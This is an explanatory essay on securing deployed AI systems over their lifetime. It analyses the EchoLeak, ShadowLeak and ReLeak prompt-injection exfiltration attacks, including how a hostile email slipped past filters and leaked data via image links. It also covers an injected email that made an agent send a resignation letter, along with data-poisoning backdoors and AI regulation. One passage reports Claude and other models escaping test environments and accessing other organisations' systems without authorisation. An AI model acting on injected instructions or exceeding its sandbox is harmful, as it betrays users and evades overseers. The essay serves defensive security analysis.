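# Keeping deployed AI systems secure, and showing that they are

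## What it means for a deployed AI system to be secure

A deployed AI system is secure to the extent that it keeps doing what its operator permits, and nothing the operator forbids, while someone tries to make it do otherwise. The system includes the model and its instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, filters and hosting. It is deployed once it is in real use, rather than being built or tested by its developers. Much of its security is ordinary computer security, because it runs on servers and accounts like any other program. The rest is needed because a language model takes instructions in plain language, which attackers can also write.

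Developers usually test a system's security before release, but the result applies only to the system as it was that day. Afterwards, the developer updates the model, the operator connects the system to another mailbox, and attackers keep looking for weaknesses. Continuous security assurance means keeping the evidence for a security claim valid for the current system for as long as it runs. In 2017, AI researchers at the Asilomar conference adopted a similar principle, that AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime. People must know what they are claiming before they can keep the evidence up to date. An email assistant is a good example for working out the claim, because researchers have more than once published analyses of a real one's security.

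### One request through an email assistant

Suppose an employee opens the assistant in the company's email program and types "summarise my unread messages". An answer appears a few seconds later. In between, roughly this happens:

1. The software puts the developer's standing instructions, the system prompt, in front of the employee's sentence. They describe the assistant's job and its limits. A hostile user can try to argue the model out of them, or coax it into revealing them.
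2. A search component fetches documents that bear on the question, here the unread emails, and pastes their text in as well. Anybody who can send the employee an email can therefore put text in front of the model.
3. An input filter checks the text for signs of an attack. Often this is a guard classifier, a separate model that blocks or flags forbidden inputs or outputs. The attacker's job at this point is to sound boring.
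4. The model turns the whole pile of text into an answer. Its habits come from training, so somebody who tampered with the training data a year ago may already have influenced the result.
5. If the task needs it, the model calls tools, for example to search another folder or send a message. The tools run under some account's permissions, which cap what a successful attack can reach.
6. An output filter strips out what the answer must not contain, such as links to unknown sites, and the email program displays the rest. Display sounds harmless, but a program that loads pictures automatically will contact whichever server hosts them.
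7. Logs record the question, the retrieved text, the tool calls and the answer, unless the attacker has found a route that leaves no trace in them.

Underneath all this sits the hosting, with its passwords and unpatched servers, which attackers can go after in the traditional way.

A weakness peculiar to language models is that they receive the developer's instructions, an employee's question and a stranger's email as text through the same channel. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can defend a database by checking that the input has the expected structure, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that natural language has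 no fixed structure to check against.

Their paper examines the first known prompt injection that could steal data from a commercial assistant in service, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The security firm Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. An outsider sent an employee one email, worded like a business request to a human reader, and the input classifier let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, the search component fetched the email, and the model followed its instructions and wrote confidential text into the web address of a picture. The output filter removed links but missed one way of writing them. The employee's program loaded pictures only from approved domains, but one of these was a Microsoft service that passed the request along to the attacker. The attack required no clicks and worked even though Copilot had no tool for sending email.

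Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before it became public, and found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) observes that the attack combined actions that are each legitimate on their own: receiving an email, retrieving documents the user may read, and opening a public web address. It discusses EchoLeak alongside ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data left from the provider's side, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software could both show nothing.

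Fixing the flaws behind one attack does not rule out others. On 3 December 2026, a year after EchoLeak, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new ways to make the same Microsoft assistant leak data by email without a click. Microsoft had patched them between 17 September and 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), and the researchers knew of no real attacks. The leaks were possible partly because a documented block on outbound traffic failed.

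### Four kinds of attack

Prompt injection, the attack in all these cases, hides instructions in content an AI system reads so that the system does what the attacker wants. The NIST taxonomy defines it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. The injection is direct when the attacker types the input, and indirect when the attacker controls an email or web page that the system will fetch. The user is often the victim of indirect injection.

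A jailbreak is an input that a user, acting as the attacker, uses to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as answering a question the developer trained it to refuse.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker controls part of the data a model learns from. Developers collect training text from the open web, sometimes using published lists of addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The attacker could use this to plant a backdoor, a phrase that works as a universal jailbreak for anyone who knows it.

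Model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, means learning a model's architecture or its parameters (the numbers set by training) by sending it chosen queries. So far this has only partly succeeded. In NIST's report, Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that exact extraction is impossible and an attack that recovered the internal width and one layer of commercial language models. A thief who breaks into a server and copies the parameter file gets all the parameters, but NIST leaves that threat to conventional cybersecurity.

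The same taxonomy sorts attackers by their goals and capabilities. They may want to disable the system, make it perform incorrectly, extract private information, or use it for a forbidden purpose. They may be able to send queries, alter documents the system will retrieve, alter training data, or change the model itself. These goals and capabilities help specify what a given system is secure against.

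### Secure against whom, and in what respect

A threat model specifies which attackers are considered, what they can do and what must be protected from them. Reddy and Gujral give one for EchoLeak. The attacker wants internal files or messages, has no account or insider help, and can send email to staff. The victim has Copilot switched on and uses it at least occasionally, and Copilot can read whatever the victim can read. Whether the system is secure depends on these assumptions. For example, even a perfect defence against hostile email would not stop an attacker who has an employee's password.

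The other half is a policy, a rule about what the system must and must not do. "Mailbox content does not leave the company without the employee's approval" is a policy. Without one, nobody can tell a leak from intended behavior, since forwarding documents to outsiders is a normal part of office work.

A security claim combines the policy and the attacker with a degree, stating how well a given system resists given attackers. For the email assistant, the claim might be that an outsider who can only send mail to staff succeeds in extracting mailbox content in fewer than one attempt in ten thousand. Somebody could test and refute that claim. "The assistant is secure" leaves out the attacker, the policy and the degree, and readers tend to fill them in in the system's favor.

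*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes proofs about AI systems as having the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". In a security claim, the threat model is part of φ and the policy is part of ψ. The claim can be true and still protect nobody, either because real attackers can do more than φ allows or because ψ omits something important. The paper's example of a bad ψ is a requirement that a robot vacuum cleaner collect as much dirt as possible, which the robot meets by emptying its container on the floor and collecting the same dirt again.

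People who agree on the attacker and the policy can still rate the damage differently. Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Both ratings describe an attack over the network that needs no privileges and no action by the user.

### Security, safety, reliability and robustness

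People use these four words loosely, which causes practical problems because the tools that provide one don't necessarily provide another. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent, defining safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attack. Security involves an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability that the adversary can use.

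In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), Qi and colleagues illustrate the difference between safety and security with a message sent down a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to see whether noise has garbled anything. This works well for noise but not for deliberate tampering, because someone who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match. Stopping a forger requires a code that depends on a secret key. Qi and colleagues say that existing AI safety measures likewise reduce accidental harm but are not robust enough against deliberate attacks.

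Not everyone follows this usage. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter, which is a legitimate choice of terminology. The narrower usage is more convenient for deciding what to test, but security and safety problems can still lead to each other. If an attacker hijacks a car and it crashes, a security failure has caused a safety failure. In the other direction, propagandists can exploit a model's known bias.

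Reliability means doing the job consistently under ordinary conditions, and it is measured as an average. A dosing assistant that gives one wrong answer in ten thousand ordinary questions may be reliable enough to be useful. But an attacker who discovers which question produces the wrong answer, and can arrange for it to be asked, gets a wrong answer every time. Average performance in ordinary use is therefore very weak evidence of security, however large the sample.

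Robustness is the least consistently defined of the four terms. Russell and colleagues used it as a broad term covering verification, validity, security and human control, and defined security as preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties". In the NIST taxonomy, it means the ability of a machine-learning system to withstand attacks. Other researchers use it to mean that performance holds up when the inputs drift away from the training data, with no attacker involved. The term causes no confusion as long as the writer says what the system is robust to.

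### Four cases

If an assistant gives a nurse the wrong drug dose and no attacker was involved, that is a failure of safety and reliability, not security, even if someone dies. Lin and colleagues use incorrect medical advice as their example of a safety problem, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy that arises without an adversary from their scope. If the wrong dose came from a false dosing table that a stranger had planted on a web page the assistant consults, it would be a security failure. The nurse would see the same answer in either case, so the hospital needs a record of what the assistant retrieved before it can decide which team should investigate.

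An agent that leaks a file after reading a hostile email, as in EchoLeak, has failed to be secure under the definition, even if no server was breached, because an attacker within the threat model caused a breach of the policy on confidential data. Computer scientists have long called this kind of program a confused deputy, meaning one that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of somebody who has none. The same failure can happen without a leak. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the agent in OpenAI's web browser, in which an automated attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

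The chatbot with good filters and an account that can read every mailbox in the company is harder to judge, because nothing has happened yet. Whether it is secure depends on the missing parts of the claim. Suppose its filter stops 99 in 100 hostile emails, and each new attempt has an independent chance of getting through. An attacker who sends 300 different emails then has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). That one success can expose everybody's mail, rather than the single mailbox it would expose if the assistant were confined to one employee's mail. A nosy colleague may need only to ask politely about the finance director's correspondence, a request that contains no attack for the filter to detect.

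So the filter may work as advertised even though there is little basis for calling the system secure. For the same reason, NIST advises designers to assume that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it. OpenAI similarly advises users of its browser to keep the agent logged out of websites unless the task requires a login. Narrower permissions reduce what an attacker can gain from a successful attack, even one that nobody has thought of, though they do not make the attack less likely to succeed.

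The last case is an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to download and cannot recall. Someone downloads the model and trains it a little further, until it no longer refuses anything. The NIST taxonomy calls this fine-tuning circumvention and lists it among attacks that enable misuse, which it defines as attacks that get around restrictions the system's owner imposed. But here the person who removed the restrictions owns the running system. Under that owner's policy, no one has done anything unauthorised, so the system is as secure as it was before.

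Whether this is a security failure under the developer's policy depends on what the developer claimed. If the developer claimed that the safeguards would survive an attacker who holds the parameters, that claim is now false, and this is a security failure. If the developer claimed only that the safeguards resist people typing into a chat window, no security claim has failed, although the world may well be more dangerous. Because a policy belongs to a particular party, two parties can correctly give opposite answers about the same event, as long as each states whose policy they are applying.

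### Counting a defeated purpose as a break-in

Penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, have long counted an attack as successful if they read a forbidden file, gain administrator privileges or take over a machine. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf (2026) argue that this definition is too narrow for AI. They would count a system as penetrated if, under an explicit threat model, an attacker can feasibly make the AI violate one of the system's operational objectives. An operational objective is an outcome or constraint that the system must preserve even under attack. Compromising a server or a password is still one way to cause such a violation, and in many systems the main one.

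Their worked example is an assistant in a security operations centre, the team that watches a company's network for intruders. The assistant summarises alerts, recommends how severe each one is and drafts notes for the analysts. Destructive actions need a human's approval. The attacker has no account and cannot touch the model, but the assistant reads the traces that intruders leave in file names, web pages and email headers. The attacker uses one of these traces to plant an instruction telling automated systems to treat the related alerts as false alarms. If the assistant follows it, a serious alert drops down the list and perhaps no analyst opens it. The assistant has then failed at the job the company bought it for, even though no file has leaked and nobody has taken over a machine. Human approval does not help much, because the analyst approves or rejects only what the assistant shows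 her.

To test for this, the tester first defines failure, such as a severe alert falling below the threshold for mandatory human review. The tester then runs the alert without the planted text to confirm that the assistant normally handles it correctly, and runs it many times with the text, because a model's output varies from run to run. For each run, the tester records the model version, the instructions, the retrieved documents, the tool permissions and the final state of the alert. This example illustrates the method and supports the claim that such a test is possible, but it includes no measured success rate, so it is not evidence of how often real assistants fail.

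The proposal also departs less from existing practice than its title suggests. NIST already defines an integrity violation as forcing a system to misperform against its intended objectives, which covers the manipulated alert. EchoLeak received an ordinary vulnerability number because data theft is a security failure under any definition. The proposal does change the standard for passing a test. A tester who shows that planted text reliably buries alerts could report the system as "penetrated", even without taking control of anything, and the company would have to treat it accordingly.

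The obvious objection to treating all induced, unwanted behaviour as a security failure is that it covers too much. People manipulate chatbots all the time, and a customer who talks a shop's assistant into writing a rude limerick would have caused a security incident. A security team that had to handle every such output would have no time for other work, and "security failure" would come to mean "the model did something bad".

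Allahbakhsh and colleagues anticipate this and require more than manipulation. A security finding needs a feasible path for a stated attacker, an observed behaviour and an objective that the behaviour violated. If an attacker can steer the system but no objective was violated, the tester instead records a behavioural susceptibility, which may call for monitoring or further tests. If the system misbehaves but no attacker has a feasible path, it is a quality problem for someone else to handle. The limerick is a susceptibility at most, unless the shop has made politeness an objective. The wrong drug dose with no attacker is a quality problem, however serious.

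This seems right as far as it goes, but it depends almost entirely on the list of objectives. Allahbakhsh and colleagues concede that objectives are hard to specify, since they depend on context and are partly value judgements. A tester can use an objective like "High-severity incidents must not be downgraded or closed without human analyst confirmation", because anyone can check whether it was violated, but not one like "The assistant should be trustworthy". The operator should settle the list before testing begins, but an operator who would rather not find a certain failure can still leave out the corresponding objective. It is also unsettled how many successes in how many trials count as a penetration. The paper sensibly says that a rare failure matters more when the system has more authority, but it gives no threshold.

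The email assistant needs several security objectives. An objective that mailbox content must not leave the company without approval would rule out EchoLeak. It would not rule out the resignation letter, which contained no secrets and went to a colleague, so the operator needs another objective about messages sent in the employee's name. Neither objective covers a morning summary that, at a stranger's request, leaves out the one email the employee needed to see.

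## The Asilomar principles and what became of them

The best-known early statement that AI systems should stay secure for as long as they run dates from January 2017. That month the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered researchers from universities and companies at Asilomar in California. The organisers wanted to know whether people in the field agreed on how to manage AI. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they first collected opinions from existing reports on AI's opportunities and threats and condensed them into draft principles. Before the meeting, they surveyed attendees for suggested changes and rewrote much of the draft. At Asilomar, small groups corrected it, added some principles and, in several cases, wrote competing versions of the same principle. All the attendees then gave their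 opinion of every version, and 23 principles each won the support of at least 90 per cent of them.

A 90 per cent threshold favours vague wording, because people who disagree can each read their own view into it. The figure also covers only the people who attended. Many others signed later, and the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) now shows 5,720 signatures, but a signature does not commit the signer's employer to anything.

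### Principle 6, clause by clause

The sixth principle, headed "Safety", states that AI systems "should be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime ...".

Principle 6 states that AI systems should be safe and secure, but it doesn't specify whether the developer, the company that deploys the system or the firm that hosts it is responsible for making them so. Principle 9 partly settles this by giving designers and builders of advanced systems responsibility for the moral implications of the systems' use and misuse. It leaves out operators, although an operator usually decides which mailboxes an email assistant can read.

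The phrase "safe and secure" doesn't specify an attacker, a policy or a required degree of safety or security, so nobody could test a system against it as written. John Havens, an executive director at the engineering association IEEE, asked for more words to explain the phrase when Conn (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected researchers' reactions to the principle for the institute.

The phrase "throughout their operational lifetime" means that passing tests at release is not enough. Havens thought it more important than "safe and secure", which nobody would oppose. But it is unclear when that lifetime starts and ends. An attacker can poison training data before a system goes into operation, so the developer has to start securing it earlier. A company may also stop supporting a product that its customers still use. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so on a literal reading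 its developer would be responsible for its security for as long as anyone runs a copy.

The phrase "verifiably so" drew the most comment. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, pointed out that it could mean a mathematical or logical proof, which might be impossible. It could also mean taking measures to show that a good outcome is most likely, which might not be enough when there is a small risk of catastrophe. A small risk is a bigger problem for security than for accidents, because an attacker can keep trying until the unlikely outcome happens.

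Havens had in mind something more practical, a certificate or checklist that two people can both examine even if they disagree about what "safe and secure" means. One of them can then ask why it covers items 1 to 10 and leaves out 11 to 15. This helps people who did not build the system see gaps. But a system can meet every item on a complete checklist and still be insecure. For example, an auditor could have ticked the box for every defence that EchoLeak got past.

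Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, doubted that formal proofs would scale to complex and learned behaviour. She added that as AI advances, it becomes less clear what the constraints should be and easier to forget an important one. She suggested building safety in from the start instead of adding it to a finished system. Susan Schneider, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, considered systems that can rewrite their own code. She said people might not understand a superintelligent system's program in the first place, let alone after the system had changed it. A milder version of her point applies to ordinary systems in 2026, because a developer who updates a model replaces the version that was verified.

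### A sensible limit or an escape clause

The comma before "and verifiably so" suggests that "where applicable and feasible" limits only verification, and that the duty to be secure has no exceptions. Conn's article prints the sentence without the comma, so perhaps nobody at the institute intended that distinction.

There is a decent case for the exemption. Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will behave properly on every possible email, and companies would ignore a principle that required such proof. Some systems, such as a spelling checker with no network connection, hardly need it.

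The company that would have to pay for verification also judges whether it is feasible. Feasibility depends partly on how the company designs the system. If a company gives its assistant access to every mailbox and keeps no logs, its own choices have made verification infeasible, and under the clause it doesn't have to try.

So the clause seems reasonable when applied to one claim at a time but far too generous when applied to a whole system. The operator of an email assistant cannot verify that the model will ignore all hostile instructions, but it can verify that the assistant's account opens only one mailbox and that the email program contacts only certain addresses. The operator can then design the system so that less depends on the model's behaviour. Principle 6 doesn't require this. Principle 21 comes closer, since it requires planning and mitigation for risks "commensurate with their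 expected impact". Together they support a rule that the less anyone can verify about a system, the less power it should have, but that is an interpretation, and a company could sign both principles without accepting it.

Several other principles bear on lifetime security:

- Principle 5 asks teams to cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". Security after release is a tempting corner to cut, because it costs money every month and customers rarely see it.
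- Principle 7 asks that people be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. The hospital with the wrong drug dose would depend on it.
- Principle 10 asks for highly autonomous systems whose goals and behaviours "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". It makes no exception for feasibility, which is odd, since this is probably harder to verify than security.
- Principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth in quality or quantity.

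Principle 2 calls for funding research on questions that include how to make future systems robust enough to do what people want "without malfunctioning or getting hacked". The attendees thus treated resistance to hacking as a problem that still needed research, which makes the feasibility clause look more like an admission that nobody in 2017 knew how to meet the whole duty than like a loophole.

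### The research agenda behind the principle

Much of the thinking was already in the research agenda by Russell and colleagues, which grew out of an earlier conference in 2015 and served as the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. They divided the work of making AI robust into four aims:

- Verification means proving that a system has certain formally stated properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
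- Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements doesn't have unwanted behaviours and consequences. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by people without authority.
- Control means keeping meaningful human control over a system after it starts operating. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

EchoLeak shows why it helps to distinguish verification, validity, security and control. The output filter missed a link it should have caught, which was a failure of verification. The list of approved domains worked as specified and still let the data out, so the specification was wrong, which was a failure of validity. The model followed instructions in a stranger's email, which was a failure of security. Control worked, in that Microsoft could repair the assistant on its own servers. A company that had spent its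 whole budget on any one of the four would still have had serious problems.

Principle 6 covers the four aims in one sentence. "Verifiably" corresponds to verification, "secure" to security, and "safe" mostly to validity. No word corresponds to control, but keeping a system secure throughout its lifetime requires being able to change it. Russell and colleagues also anticipated Schneider's problem, noting that because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a formal system powerful enough to be useful cannot be used in the obvious way to verify a similar successor.

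### Does defence against attackers also make a system safe?

Ian Goodfellow, then a research scientist at Google Brain, told Conn that if a method stops even a malicious attacker from making an AI take an undesirable action, the AI is even less likely to choose such an action on its own. Traditional security techniques would then offer a concrete path to AI safety.

This would be very convenient if it were true, because security engineers have decades of experience to draw on. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises, of which Goodfellow stated only the first:

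1. The method stops an attacker who is trying to cause an undesirable action.
2. The attacker can bring about any situation that might also arise by accident.
3. The actions the method prevents include everything that would be undesirable without an attacker.
4. The method limits what the system does, instead of keeping attackers away from it.

If all four hold, the conclusion follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the chance of an undesirable action is at most ε in every situation an attacker can arrange. If ordinary use involves only those situations, the chance in ordinary use is an average of numbers no higher than ε, so it is also at most ε. The secret-key code in Qi and colleagues' comparison of safety and security is a good example because it stops a forger and also detects random noise.

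Premise 2 often fails. For example, an outsider who attacks the email assistant can send emails but cannot type the employee's requests. If a share δ of ordinary situations lies outside X, the guarantee weakens to roughly ε + δ, since anything might happen in those situations. With ε at one in ten thousand and δ at 2 per cent, the bound on accidents is about 2 per cent, or about 200 times the bound on attacks. An assistant that resists every hostile email might still delete a year of correspondence when an employee types "clear out the old stuff".

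The difference between validity and security is a problem for premise 3. The operator's security policy might forbid sending mailbox content outside the company without requiring accuracy, so a system could satisfy the policy and still summarise a contract wrongly. The method can also cause new failures, such as when a strict filter blocks a nurse's legitimate question about an overdose.

Premise 4 matters most in practice. Passwords, request limits and filters for hostile emails all hinder attackers, but they don't change the system's own tendencies. By contrast, denying the system's account permission to delete mail prevents it from doing so, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless employee or the model's own mistake.

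Recent incidents fit this distinction. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. No outsider had hijacked the models, so a filter for hostile instructions would have had nothing to catch. A working barrier between the test environment and the internet would have prevented the incidents whatever their cause. Russell and colleagues had proposed research on such "containers", and on defending against attacks from within a system as well as from outside.

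Goodfellow's argument is therefore sound for defences that restrict the system's actions, but weak for those that detect or exclude attackers. Many current defences of language models work by detection, so a company cannot assume that spending on security also makes its system safer.

### Signatures without enforcement

Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI safety and ethics and had attended the 2015 conference, did not want to sign the principles and explained why within weeks of the meeting. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) argued that the principles contained good intentions and a lot of ambiguity, and that their transparency requirements were much too narrow because they covered only harm and judicial decisions. Hibbard objected that the public would have to trust "technology elites" both to follow the principles and to interpret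 them reasonably. He wanted the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems made known to everyone.

Principle 6 uses the word "verifiably" without specifying who gets to verify, so a company that tests its own system and shows nobody the results could consider itself compliant. Hibbard cited Volkswagen as an example of why that isn't enough, because the company used trade secrecy to hide software that cheated emissions tests.

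Hibbard's remedy is harder to accept for security. He replied to the worry about helping "bad guys" by arguing that data, rather than algorithms, is the real barrier to building advanced AI. That may reassure people who fear copycat developers, but it doesn't help a security team, because an attacker with a copy of a company's filter can practise against it in private until something gets through. An outside auditor with confidential access would address much of Hibbard's concern without giving attackers a copy, provided the auditor is free to report bad news.

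A simpler complaint is that nothing enforces the principles. They create no inspector, penalty or complaints procedure, and a signatory who ignores Principle 6 loses at most some reputation. The people involved never claimed otherwise. Toby Walsh, one of the signatories, called the principles "just a start", and the philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that safety also means policy and norm-setting. It is fair to judge the principles partly by whether governments and companies later took on enforceable duties.

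### The lifetime duty in Europe

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its own AI principles. One of them is that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". This clearly resembles Asilomar's Principle 6, though the similarity doesn't prove that the drafters borrowed from it. The OECD text improves on Principle 6 by naming who should act. "AI actors", a term that includes organisations that deploy or operate AI, should manage risks continuously in each phase of a system's life. The text is a recommendation to governments, so it doesn't legally bind companies.

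The European Union's AI Act, a regulation published in July 2024, creates legal duties. Its strictest rules for systems in service apply to "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples, and doesn't list ordinary email assistants. Three of the regulation's articles together come close to Principle 6, and all three place duties on the provider, roughly the company that puts the system on the market under its name.

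Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* mentions measures against data and model poisoning, adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) and breaches of confidentiality. It also says the technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context.

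Article 72 covers monitoring. According to the law firm CMS, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies. Where relevant, the analysis must include how the system interacts with other AI systems. This is the most important of the three for continuous assurance, because the provider cannot rely on the original test results alone.

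According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, a provider must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The European Commission (2025) explained in draft guidelines that one purpose of reporting is to let authorities take timely corrective measures. The duty depends on harm and on somebody noticing it, so a provider that finds and fixes a dangerous flaw before anyone exploits it has no serious incident to report, and an attack that leaves no trace in the logs will not produce a report either.

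The dates have moved. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the amending regulation, which bears the date 8 July 2026 and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force three days later, as the law firm Cooley notes, just before the first high-risk rules would have started to apply on 2 August. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* now gives two starting dates for the security requirement:

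- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as CV sorting and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU law already regulates, listed in Annex I

The duty to report incidents applies earlier, from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. On paper, a provider must report serious incidents sixteen months or more before its system has to be secure. This may mean little in practice, because the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) places the rules for high-risk systems as a whole under the later dates. Article 111 of the act further weakens the lifetime duty by exempting most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

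The missing technical standards were one of the reasons for the delay. "Appropriate" in Article 15 is vague, like "feasible" in Principle 6, and standards are supposed to fix this by giving engineers definite requirements. If a provider follows a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal, its system is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By late October 2026, European Parliament Research could cite one published standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The rest were still in development, including any that would define an appropriate level of cybersecurity.

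*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the delay mainly gave Brussels more time. Raposo's underlying complaint is that the act regulates too much. A security engineer could agree about the delay but draw the opposite conclusion, that people affected by high-risk systems will wait longer for protection they need.

One security duty under the act already applies. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack and to report serious incidents. Enforcement began a year later. This duty has no harmonised standard either, and the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. It instead points providers to a code of practice, but following the code does not bring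 the presumption of compliance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, so providers face questions of interpretation even under the duty now in force.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate regulation from 2024, covers more ordinary software. It applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include most connected devices and installed programs, along with remote services that the manufacturer designs and the product needs to work. An email program with a built-in assistant would probably qualify, but a chatbot that people use only through a website might not. On the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with an early warning within 24 hours. From 11 December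 2027, they must also handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and supply free security updates.

Those five years are the most concrete version of "operational lifetime" in any of these texts. A manufacturer can plan and budget for them, but the duty can lapse while people are still using the product.

### State laws and the White House accord

American law has been narrower, with three states regulating the developers of the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a 72-hour reporting deadline, and fines of up to $1 million for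 a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, from 2028.

An annual audit is at least a recurring check, which neither the Asilomar principles nor the other two states require. But these laws mainly concern catastrophes. Under California's definition, even the theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. An attack like EchoLeak, which steals data from mailboxes, would fall far below that threshold no matter how many mailboxes it affected.

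At the federal level there is a voluntary agreement. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, using the administration's new term for AI. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

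1. internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the others and receives their reports

The phrase "during training and deployment" makes this a kind of lifetime duty, broader than Principle 6 because it starts before release. Unlike Principle 6, it is mainly concerned with protecting the world from the model. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access other systems in unintended ways. Protecting the model's users from attackers gets much less attention.

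The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a weaker commitment from the White House, that each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the end of January.

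Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, and it can later weaken its voluntary promises. Still, the commitment to hire external auditors goes further than anything in the Asilomar text, because it lets someone outside the company check. How far this answers Hibbard depends on what the auditors may see and publish. As Stan points out, the companies have a deadline for hiring the auditors, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

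## What "continuous" means, and when security evidence expires

An auditor's report describes a system as it was when the auditor examined it. Continuous security assurance aims to keep the evidence valid after that. To do this, the operator needs to know what each piece of evidence depends on and notice when any of those things change. Somebody must then renew the evidence or withdraw the claim it supports.

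A one-off certificate involves none of this work. A yearly audit repeats the examination, but if the operator switches to a new model in February, the January report will describe a system no longer in use until the next audit, eleven months later. Logs record what the system did, and investigators need them after an attack. But logs can't support any claim until somebody decides what should and should not appear in them and then checks them.

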